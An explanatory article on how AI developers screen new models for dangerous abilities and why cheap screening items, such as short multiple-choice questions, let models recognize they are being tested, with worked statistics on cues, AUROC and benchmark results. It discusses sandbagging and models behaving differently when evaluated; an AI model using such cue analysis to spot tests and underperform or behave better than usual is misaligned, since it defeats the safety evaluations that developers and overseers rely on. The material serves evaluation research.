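# Why cheap AI screening evaluations are easy for models to recognize as tests

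## What a screening evaluation is and what it means to recognize one

Before releasing a new language model, AI developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own. Many developers test in two stages. A screening evaluation, sometimes called a trigger evaluation, is a cheap, mostly automated test whose result determines whether a deeper, more expensive evaluation follows. In the deep evaluation, specialists may spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, which is called expert red-teaming. Developers may also give the model long tasks with software tools, or compare how people perform with and without the model's help. Deployment is real use of a model by people or working systems, as opposed to testing.

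A screening result predicts how a model will perform in deployment only to the extent that the model performs the same way in both. That assumption needs checking if the model can tell it is being tested, and screening evaluations seem especially easy to recognize. A typical item is a short question with four lettered answers, a format few users write in. It may come from a public collection such as WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

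### Why developers screen first

Time is one reason evaluators start with quick tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes three tiers of testing. The automated tests in the lightest tier take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. The middle tier adds manual work by staff and some expert red-teaming, and its tests alone take one to two weeks. The top tier, full red-teaming, can take several weeks and sometimes includes a study of human participants. Staff move up a tier when the quicker tests produce concerning or surprising findings. The institute called the tiers a work in progress.

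Developers also use screening because they have many models to test. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026 version) reserves deep assessment for models that warrant it, because the company builds and uses a wide range of models and optimizes many of them for speed and efficiency. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it release improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up.

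### Screening in current safety frameworks

Microsoft's first stage is a "leading indicator assessment", which runs the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) in six areas: general reasoning; science and mathematics; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; autonomy, planning and tool use; and advanced software engineering. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, it measures an advanced ability instead of an application such as predicting financial markets, and it has enough prompts to allow for randomness in a model's answers. Microsoft runs the assessment during and after pre-training (the long first phase of training), after the later phases, before deployment, and at least every six months. Any model that shows frontier capabilities then goes to a "deeper capability assessment", where testers, sometimes with outside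 experts, may fine-tune it on the ability in question and connect it to whatever tools bring out its best performance.

The six areas are general abilities, not weapons or attacks. Microsoft treats general ability as a precursor of dangerous ability and considers it the most useful indicator at present. It intends to test more directly for dangerous abilities as evaluation methods mature.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes both kinds of test in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models trail the frontier. A developer that adopts it considers its model safe with respect to catastrophic risk as long as the model scores below a ceiling on general benchmarks, scores below another on low-cost benchmarks for dangerous skills, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the ceilings blank but supplies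 reference scores. One benchmark it suggests for biological weapons is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory procedures, where human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. If any condition fails, the developer begins more intensive work. For biological weapons, METR's example is an experiment in which people without expertise attempt harmless tasks that resemble weapons work, some with the model's help and some without. METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities, so it advises setting the ceilings well below expert scores.

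OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, makes the same division under other names. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level of concern. "Deep dives" gather further evidence through red-teaming, expert consultation or laboratory studies. A committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the scores and uses its judgement to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

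Google mostly uses screening for updated versions of its models. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model normally undergoes a "critical capability assessment" before its first external release, whatever its benchmark scores. For later versions, staff first use general benchmarks and other information to check whether the model's ability has grown materially. They may also run lighter versions of the main tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model remains below the levels of concern.

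Anthropic has moved away from a fixed first stage. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model met that standard if automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed a gain worth a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods), or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a public risk report every three to six months but does not prescribe a sequence of tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. In February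 2026, Anthropic (2026) also reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Screening works well for clearing models that are plainly below a threshold, but it is less useful once the best models come close to it.

### Why the second stage does not repair a miss

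A screen does more harm by passing a dangerous model than by flagging a harmless one. When it flags a harmless model, the deep evaluation corrects the mistake, and the developer loses some weeks and money. When it passes a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to run the deep evaluation, so the mistake stands. Suppose ten models have a dangerous ability and the screen flags seven of them. Even a flawless deep evaluation will find only those seven, because nobody runs it on the other three. In general, the chance of catching a dangerous model is the chance that the screen flags it multiplied by the chance that the deep evaluation then confirms the ability, so it can never exceed the screen's hit rate.

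Developers say explicitly that a low score can be enough to end testing or let a model proceed. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the "notably more capable" standard. Google deems a model acceptable for further development and deployment if its assessment finds that the model reaches none of the levels of concern. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action when scores stay below their indicative thresholds.

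OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on legal compliance, that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not prove it has. On that view a low score is more conclusive than a high one, yet a model that held back would also score low. OpenAI also says it treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound rules nothing out unless the gap between measured and real ability is small, so the two positions are in tension. To address this, OpenAI adds safety margins, and it has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show otherwise.

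Some arrangements give developers another chance to catch what a screen misses. Google assesses new frontier models without waiting for a screen. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has developers run lighter, possibly automated tests at each doubling of effective compute and at other set points. It also requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Microsoft repeats its screen several times in a model's life. Repetition helps against random error but does little against a cause that operates on every run, such as a test format that the model recognizes each time. The AI Security Institute says it is an open scientific question how often light tests miss what heavier ones would find.

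### What makes a screen cheap

The most obvious way to make an evaluation cheaper is to keep its text short. The cost of running a model grows with the number of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. A multiple-choice question uses a few hundred tokens at most, while a long agent task can use millions.

Automatic grading removes most of the labour. For multiple choice, a program only has to compare letters. For open questions, the AI Security Institute uses language models to grade each answer against a rubric. Domain experts write the rubrics, and staff calibrate the automatic graders against human scores, so the experts spend much more time on building the test than on each run.

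Developers can also reuse the same items across models, which saves them from writing new ones each time and makes the scores comparable. Screens often need comparable scores, because nobody can say that a new model is notably more capable than the last one without giving both the same test.

A cheap screening evaluation has no human participants. Red-teaming takes so much effort that testers at the institute usually try each scenario only once. Studies that measure how much a model helps people require careful design and a lot of time, and the institute considers them impractical for every domain of concern.

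A cheap screen also lacks a working environment. A question needs only text, while a test of an agent needs tools, a computer system for the agent to act on, and software that handles errors. Some tests are cheap to score but expensive to build. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target computer. A program can check the answer instantly, but someone has to build the target. METR's template allows such benchmarks even in its low-cost stage, if the developer works to bring out the model's full ability.

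The institute acknowledged that, despite these savings, automated tests do not mirror real-world use, and that evaluators should not base strong claims on them alone.

### Four things that recognition can mean

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell an evaluation from deployment. It depends on cues, which are any features of a prompt or environment that are more common in tests than in deployment, such as lettered answer options or an email from a company that does not exist. A cue need not be conclusive. Lettered answer options, for example, also appear in deployment when students paste exam questions into chatbots. Realism is how closely a test resembles deployment in the tested model's judgement, which may differ from that of the people who wrote the test.

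In the most basic case, a model can recognize a test when asked. A researcher shows the model a transcript and asks whether the transcript comes from a test. A correct answer shows that the model can tell from the transcript, but not whether it would have raised the question on its own.

It is harder to observe whether a model considers the question without being asked, because the model is working on some other task. The evidence has to come from its written reasoning or from measurements of its internal activity.

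Verbalized awareness is when a model states, in its answer or its written reasoning, that it takes the situation for a test. Researchers can count such statements, but the count may understate how often models recognize tests, since a model can recognize one without writing that down. The count may also be too high if it includes stock remarks about hypothetical scenarios.

Acting on the answer means the model behaves differently because it has classified the situation as a test. To show this, researchers have to compare its behaviour across conditions, for instance on the same task with and without a suspected cue. Even then, the behaviour may differ for another reason, since rewording a task can make it easier or harder.

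A model can have the ability to recognize a test and never use it, can remark on a test and then perform as usual, or can change its behaviour without saying so. OpenAI's provisional risk tiers for loss of control (when people cannot reliably direct or shut down a model) distinguish some of these cases. An example for the lowest tier is a model that can understand that it is in an evaluation if prompted, and that may subtly underperform when instructed. A model in the next tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Anthropic declines to guarantee future safety against sabotage by its models partly because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

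### How researchers measure it

The usual figure for the ability to tell tests from real use is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Suppose a model reads five transcripts and rates how likely each is to be a test:

| Transcript | Origin | Score |
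|---|---|---|
| A | test | 0.9 |
| B | test | 0.7 |
| C | test | 0.4 |
| D | real conversation | 0.6 |
| E | real conversation | 0.2 |

Three tests and two real conversations make six pairs. A and B each score higher than both D and E, which gives four pairs in the right order. C scores higher than E but lower than D, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so a model that gave every transcript a score of 0.9 would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though it would label all three tests correctly. The share of tests that a model identifies therefore means little without its false alarm rate.

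The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, but every score would then be under 0.5, and the model would classify nothing as a test. A high AUROC therefore shows that a model's scores separate the two groups, but not that the model would recognize unprompted that it was in a test.

P(eval) is the share of probe questions about a single transcript on which a judge model labels the transcript an evaluation, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of one test, such as before and after an attempt to make it more realistic. But it reflects the judge's opinion, and if the judge is a different model from the one under test, the two may react to different cues.

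Both measures rely on what a model writes, whereas a linear probe (unrelated to the probe questions) relies on the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. Researchers record these numbers for each transcript as a list *h*. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the sum *w·h + b* is high for tests and low for real conversations, and check the result on transcripts that they left out of the fitting. If the probe succeeds on those, the activations carry the distinction in a simple form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up a different distinction. If all the tests in the data were short and all the conversations long, a probe that detected only length would do just as well.

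Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, for any tendency of a model to respond significantly differently in safety or capability evaluations than under real conditions. That would include a model that behaves better than usual because it is in a safety test. OpenAI's listed remedies are to use testing methods that overcome the sandbagging or to make a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. Ordinary mistakes and open refusals to answer dangerous questions are not sandbagging, though refusals also lower the score. OpenAI keeps refusals out of its capability results by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

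The choice of screen affects how easy sandbagging would be to notice. To sandbag on Microsoft's benchmarks, a model would have to underperform in mathematics or programming, where its developers expect progress and would probably investigate a drop. A low score on a quiz about dangerous biology is less suspicious because it is the result people hope for.

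## The argument from low cost to easy recognition

The argument that cheap screens are easy to recognize has five steps:

1. A screen must be cheap enough to run on every model.
2. Developers make it cheap with short prompts, fixed templates, automatic grading, reused items and simulated settings.
3. These features are rare in deployment.
4. Models are sensitive to them.
5. A model can therefore often tell a screen from real use.

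The conclusion concerns ability alone. Each step is an empirical claim, and evidence could overturn any of them.

### Does a cheap screen have to look like a test?

Most people would agree that screens have to be cheap. They would no longer have to be if developers could afford a deep evaluation for every model, for instance because AI agents could do expert red-teaming as cheaply as giving a quiz. Google already skips the screen for new frontier models, but not for later versions.

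The claim that a cheap screen needs the features in step 2 is less certain. A screen that cost little and had none of them would be a counterexample, and researchers have built tests that come close. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, took 1,024 tasks that real users had sent to a chatbot. They had a language model grade the answers to each task against a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay reached the requested length. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply in conversations from an earlier deployment. The model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in production.

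Neither method can yet replace a screen for dangerous abilities. Lin and colleagues removed toxic conversations from their data, while Williams and colleagues estimate how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users, not how much it could help a determined attacker. Real queries are also hard to grade because they are open-ended and depend on context, which makes reference answers hard to obtain at scale, as Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) similarly notes that tasks that are easy to score automatically cover only a narrow range of what people do with AI. Keeping costs low therefore favours test-like formats but does not require them.

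### What real users send

Step 3 would be false if logs of real use contained these features about as often as tests do. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,039,785 conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links.

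Shortness is probably a poor cue that a prompt is a test, because real conversations are often short. About 59% of WildChat conversations consist of a single exchange. Yan and colleagues report a median of two exchanges in their own data and one in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public log. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found a median length of 248 characters for questions from three well-known benchmarks, against 113 for the opening messages of real chats. Averages can give the opposite impression because some users paste in very long texts. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,609. WildBench tasks are also long, averaging 979 characters, but Lin and colleagues deliberately left out easy tasks and very short messages.

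Benchmark questions differ from real queries much more in purpose and form than in length. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 62% of the opening requests in English were for creative writing or help with writing. Only 6% asked for factual information, and another 6% involved mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared about 6,000 real queries about climate change with about 3,000 benchmark questions on the same subject. Up to 60% of the benchmark's content was fact lookup, roughly 40 percentage points more than in the real queries. The benchmark questions mostly called for a single value, a brief statement or a choice between options, whereas users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists. These differences remained when the comparison was limited to atmospheric science, so topic does not explain them. The study covers one benchmark and used a language model for labelling, but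 the result fits a broader observation in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) that prominent benchmarks read like standardized exams or technical documents, while users write informally.

Simulated conversations can also be longer than real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real customer-service conversations with 1,000 in which a language model played the customer. The median length of the customer's text was 19 words for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. About 24% of real customers sent only one message. Simulated customers typically sent six, and a quarter of them reached the limit of eight.

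Chat logs provide little information about software that calls a model automatically. A program that sorts email may send the same template thousands of times and require a one-word answer each time. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) dropped a question from an earlier study's method because it presupposed a human user and would have mislabelled such traffic. Some automated activity seems to have entered the public logs, though. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out the later months of an expanded WildChat release, where the number of conversations spikes, to avoid most of the non-conversational activity. Fixed templates and one-word answers may be common in deployment as a whole, even if they are probably rare among people typing into a chatbot.

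### From cues to a probability

If models were not sensitive to these features, their AUROC would be close to 0.5. Li and colleagues found values between 0.76 and 0.89 for twelve models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate WildChat prompts from evaluation prompts in every model examined. But the AUROC takes no account of how common tests are, and a model that meets a suspicious prompt has to consider that too. Bayes' rule combines the two:

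*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds, before the model has seen any cue, are the number of tests for every real conversation. A cue's likelihood ratio is the share of tests that contain it divided by the share of real conversations that do. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the evidence justifies, whether or not the model does this arithmetic.

Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. A four-option question about pathogens with an instruction to answer with one letter appears in 50% of tests but only 0.01% of real chats. This cue is therefore 5,000 times as common in tests as in real chats (a likelihood ratio of 5,000). A million conversations would include 1,000 tests, 500 of them with the cue, and 999,000 real chats, about 100 of them with the cue. Of the roughly 600 conversations with the cue, 500 would be tests, so a conversation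 with the cue has about an 83% probability of being a test.

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results, all equally illustrative:

| Share of conversations that are tests | Cue in tests | Cue in real chats | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 33% |
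| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 5% |

Making the cue more common in tests has a limited effect, because even a cue that appeared in every test would only double the ratio. The cue's frequency in deployment can vary by a factor of 100 or more, so it usually determines whether a test is the more likely explanation. A test is more likely only when tests with the cue outnumber real chats with it. In the example, that stops being true once the cue appears in more than about one real chat in 2,000.

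A weak cue is therefore poor evidence of a test when tests are rare. If a feature appears in 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations, a conversation with that feature has an 89% chance of being a test in an equal mix of the two. The chance falls to 0.8% if only one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Li and colleagues used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, so a model could do well on their benchmark and still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic. Researchers could refute the argument's conclusion by showing that models raise mostly false alarms when actual screening items and real conversations appear in realistic proportions.

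If a feature is equally common in tests and deployment, its likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it does not change the odds that the model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes this point about whole tasks: if tests and deployment have the same mix of tasks, the tasks themselves will arouse suspicion about as often in both.

The prior probability that a conversation is a test is the hardest number to estimate, because a model cannot see how much of the current traffic consists of tests and has to rely on the expectation it acquired in training. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, predicts that models' reasoning about oversight will increasingly diverge from the true proportions. Developers monitor real use, build tests from real transcripts and may train on deployment data, which blurs the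 boundary between testing and deployment. A model that expects tests to be common will recognize more of them, but it will also mistake more real conversations for tests.

### Several cues and many questions

Screening items usually contain several cues. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the cues occur independently of each other, both among tests and among real conversations. In practice, they tend to occur together. Devbunova notes that evaluation prompts usually combine a benchmark format with a neutral style.

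Suppose lettered options appear in 50% of tests and 0.1% of real chats, a ratio of 500. An instruction to answer with one letter appears in 40% of tests and 0.05% of real chats, a ratio of 800. These ratios can't simply be multiplied, because people rarely ask for a one-letter answer unless they have given lettered options. If they never do, both cues appear together in 40% of tests and 0.05% of real chats, so the combined ratio is still 800. Once the model has seen the options, the instruction multiplies the odds of a test by only 1.6. If one in 1,000 conversations is a test, a conversation with both cues has a 44% probability of being one. Multiplying the ratios would give 400,000 and a probability of 99.8%.

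Evaluators usually run each question of a screen in a separate context, so the model does not become more certain that it is being tested as the screen goes on. The copy of the model that answers question 500 has not seen the other 499. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, represent a similar situation as a game with imperfect recall, in which a deployed copy cannot remember having passed the test. If one question justifies a 33% suspicion of being tested, a similar question later in the screen justifies the same 33%. For the same reason, a template that reveals the test on one question will probably reveal it on the others. Cues do accumulate when evaluators put many questions into one context, or when a model works on a single long task.

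The evaluator, by contrast, sees all the answers. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, inserts a vulnerability 1% of the time. If it passes 1,000 tests without inserting one, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. They call this argument naïve because it assumes that the assistant behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. Pooling answers can also help evaluators catch deliberate failure, but only under some conditions. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) reports a simulation in which a likelihood-ratio test distinguished sandbagging from honest incompetence almost perfectly when the safety threshold was lenient. Under the strictest threshold, which allowed at most one extremely dangerous response, the test was almost useless in many cases.

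### The student with the same question

The likelihood ratio already accounts for real students who send the same quiz questions, because the cue's frequency in real chats includes them. If a student's prompt and a test prompt are identical, a model can't tell them apart from the text alone. But the fewer real chats contain such questions, the more strongly a quiz question suggests a test.

Studying is a common use. *How2Everything* (2026) cites a figure of 10.2% of ChatGPT conversations for tutoring or teaching, compared with about 7% in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the public logs may understate it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, treats coursework, work and personal use as the three main purposes. But much of this activity does not involve pasting in a quiz. One student interviewed for *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for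 Learning* (2024) asked ChatGPT to write mock quizzes, so the questions came from the model.

Even people who have a test question in front of them often do not copy it. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave paid participants questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and asked them to work out the answers with a chatbot. Only 34% of the conversations mirrored the benchmark, meaning that the participant began with a nearly exact copy of the question, the model answered it, and the participant submitted that answer. The share who copied the question may be higher, since a conversation had to meet all three conditions. The participants did not choose their questions, however, and the study does not directly estimate how often students paste one in. A student who does paste one in has little reason to demand a one-letter answer.

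The objection is strongest for ordinary school subjects. Suppose that 10% of real chats are about studying and that one in 100 of those contains a four-option question, so that such questions appear in 0.1% of real chats. If they appear in 50% of tests, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test, then a conversation containing one has only a 33% probability of being a test. Now suppose that one in 100 of the students' questions is about pathogens, so that these appear in 0.001% of real chats, and that 5% of tests contain such a question. Pathogen questions are then 5,000 times as common in tests as in real chats, and the probability is back to 83%. These numbers are also only illustrative, but they show how a dangerous subject can make a test recognizable even when its format is common among students.

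## How well models tell tests from real use

One of the first recorded signs of evaluation awareness came from Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic announced in March 2024 (*Claude 3 Model Card*, 2024). Staff had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings among documents on programming, start-ups and careers, then asked the model about the toppings. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it*, the model found the sentence, noted that it didn't fit with the other documents, and suspected that someone had put it there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Nobody had asked whether this was a test, so the remark is a case of verbalized awareness. But one remark can't show how often models recognize tests, or how often they mistake real use for a test.

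Laine and colleagues made the question measurable in the same year with their Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark for what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Li and colleagues describe seven components of that knowledge, one of which requires the model to sort short excerpts into testing and deployment. Manek (2026) explains in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* that later researchers have relied heavily on one part of the dataset, which has 200 items from evaluations and 200 from deployment.

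In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts of whole conversations, rather than excerpts, from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which ones were tests. Li and colleagues give the best AUROC as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. People did better overall, at about 0.92 by Devbunova's account. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report that the models' judgements correlated strongly with people's. They also list some of the cues that Needham's study identified: vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges. Agent tasks are expensive to build and run, so the high score on them is an early sign that an expensive test can be easy to recognize.

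### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues built EvalDetectBench to repeat the measurement on newer models with a revised method. It has 746 transcripts of tests and real use. The tests come from 29 benchmarks, including several that developers now use to assess new models. The real transcripts include coding sessions that programmers published, chats that users shared through public links, and conversations scraped from the web. For many of the tests, the team generated new transcripts with each model under study, so that each model judged transcripts of its own behaviour.

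Only 24% of the test transcripts are agent tasks, compared with 44% of the real ones, so a model that labeled every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUROC of about 0.60. Some of the labels are also debatable, because twenty of the "real" transcripts use prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming set, and red-teamers are testing a model.

To obtain P(eval), the researchers have each judge model answer probe questions with one of two labels. They wrote or adapted 20 such questions. Seventeen ask more or less directly whether the conversation is an evaluation, and the other three ask indirectly, for example whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world.

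Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model. They took a fifth of the transcripts, tried every combination of up to five questions (21,699 in all), and kept the one with the highest AUROC. The best combination varied widely between models. One question was in the sets chosen for five closed models but did no better than chance for a sixth, GPT-5.4. Choosing questions this way raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over the fixed set, although three of the six closed models did not improve.

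The resulting scores are as follows:

| Judge model | Released | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.87 |
| Four open models | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

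These figures are probably slightly too high, because they include the transcripts that the team used to choose the questions. The effect seems small, since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still reached about 0.90 on transcripts that weren't used for that choice. Within each closed family, the newest model did best, though for Anthropic the effect of age is hard to separate from that of size and price, because Haiku is its cheap line. No judge in the set is newer than March 2026, so if the trend has continued, current models score higher.

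### Who wrote the transcript

Real conversations contain the writing of many different models, and Li and colleagues found that P(eval) varies with the model that wrote the session. They took real coding sessions by six models and had each model judge sessions from all six, with about 50 transcripts for each of the 36 pairings. Since all the sessions were real, P(eval) should not have depended on which model wrote them. Yet every judge gave its lowest scores to the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about 0.155 below the rest.

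In an analysis of variance, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in P(eval) and the judge for 27.08%. Particular pairings of writer and judge accounted for another 3.21%, and everything else, such as differences between individual conversations, for the remaining 58.47%. Judges gave similar scores to transcripts from their own model family and from other families, with mean P(eval) of 0.498 and 0.521 respectively.

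The mix of models that produced the real transcripts affects any comparison between studies. With the same judges and tests, a researcher whose real transcripts came mostly from Claude would get higher AUROCs than one who used GPT's, because Claude's transcripts look less like tests. The mix can also change which judge scores highest.

Reply style seems to be the main cause. The team cut the conversations down to the user's first message and one reply. The six writers' mean scores spanned 0.147 with the original replies, but only 0.096 when each judge wrote its own reply instead. Claude's users had sent the most test-like requests, but its style of replying more than offset this.

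In OpenAI's simulated deployments, the new model rewrites only the last reply of a real conversation, but the original writer's traces don't seem to be mostly in that reply. When Li and colleagues regenerated the last one, three, five or nine messages, the original writer's share of the variance stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%, with no steady decline, presumably because the earlier messages preserve its style. These results are compatible with the low rate of suspicion that OpenAI observed, because a trace can shift a model's answer to a direct question without leading the model to raise the subject itself.

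The simplest remedy is to take the real conversations from the judge's own family. A developer may have too few of those, especially before a release, so Li and colleagues also offer a statistical correction. It sorts the real transcripts into groups by the writer's family and by type (chat or agent), and expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from its group's mean. It then converts the result to the mean and spread of the judge's own family:

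*corrected score = 0.9 × original score + 0.1 × adjusted score*

The correction raised AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought them closer to the values for own-family conversations alone. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties. Five two-way answers allow only six possible scores, so tests and real transcripts often tie, and even a tiny change to the real transcripts' scores breaks those ties. The scores in the table above are uncorrected.

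How well models tell tests from real use also depends on the task. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* summarized tasks for which staff at the AI Security Institute had used Claude Code, a programming assistant, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. It then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated. The best model picked out the simulated one in 62% of cases, roughly an AUROC of 0.62, and most did worse than chance. Models did better when the simulation included an opportunity to sabotage safety research, which has no counterpart in the institute's ordinary coding work.

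### When nearly everything looks like a test

It would be natural to infer from an AUROC of 0.8 that a model usually gives the right answer when someone asks whether a conversation is a test. A comparison of measurement methods from 2025, which Li and colleagues cite because the methods disagreed, shows otherwise. It used 976 of the transcripts from Needham and colleagues, half from benchmarks and half from real use, and five models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models saw only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's first message. The comparison covered five methods:

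- Ask the model whether the conversation is a test, in five different wordings, and take the majority answer.
- Ask it five times for the probability of a test and take the average.
- Ask what the user's real motive is, and have a second model check whether the answer mentions testing.
- Ask nothing, and search the model's written reasoning for mentions of testing while it works on the task.
- Force the model to begin its reply with a word such as "evaluation" or "deployment", and see which is more probable.

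When asked either of the two direct questions, all the models except GPT-5 Mini labelled most of the tests correctly but also labelled most of the real conversations as tests. The question about motives caused fewer false alarms, but its results were not far from guessing. The models' written reasoning so rarely mentioned testing that the method based on it classified almost every transcript as real use. Word probabilities were close to useless. DeepSeek R1, for example, splits "Evaluation" into "E" and "valuation", so the method measured how likely a reply was to begin with the letter E.

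Even the two direct questions often led to different verdicts on the same transcript. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two methods always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, ranged from 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Increasing the number of answers per transcript from five to as many as 25 did not significantly change GPT-5 Mini's kappa.

A model can call nearly everything a test and still have a good AUROC, because the AUROC ignores where the model draws the line. Suppose that a model rates 100 tests and 100 real conversations as follows:

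| Score | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

The AUROC is 0.80. If any score above 0.5 counts as "test", the model labels all 100 tests correctly but only 10 of the 100 real conversations. With a cut-off of 0.9, it labels 80 tests and 75 real conversations correctly. The scores can help distinguish tests from real use, but finding a good cut-off requires labelled examples, which a model doesn't have in the middle of a conversation.

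The materials also explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. EvalDetectBench uses full transcripts and mostly newer models. In the comparison, a preliminary check with Qwen3-32B suggested that full transcripts are slightly easier to classify than opening messages. Opening messages are more relevant to screening evaluations, since a typical item contains nothing else.

### The question is itself a cue

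A model asked whether a conversation is a test learns from the question that it might be one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking may therefore create the awareness that researchers want to measure. This priming also appeared in the comparison of five methods, even though its question was about the user's intentions and did not mention tests. In early trials, the models labelled about 25% of the transcripts as tests because they took that question as a sign of one.

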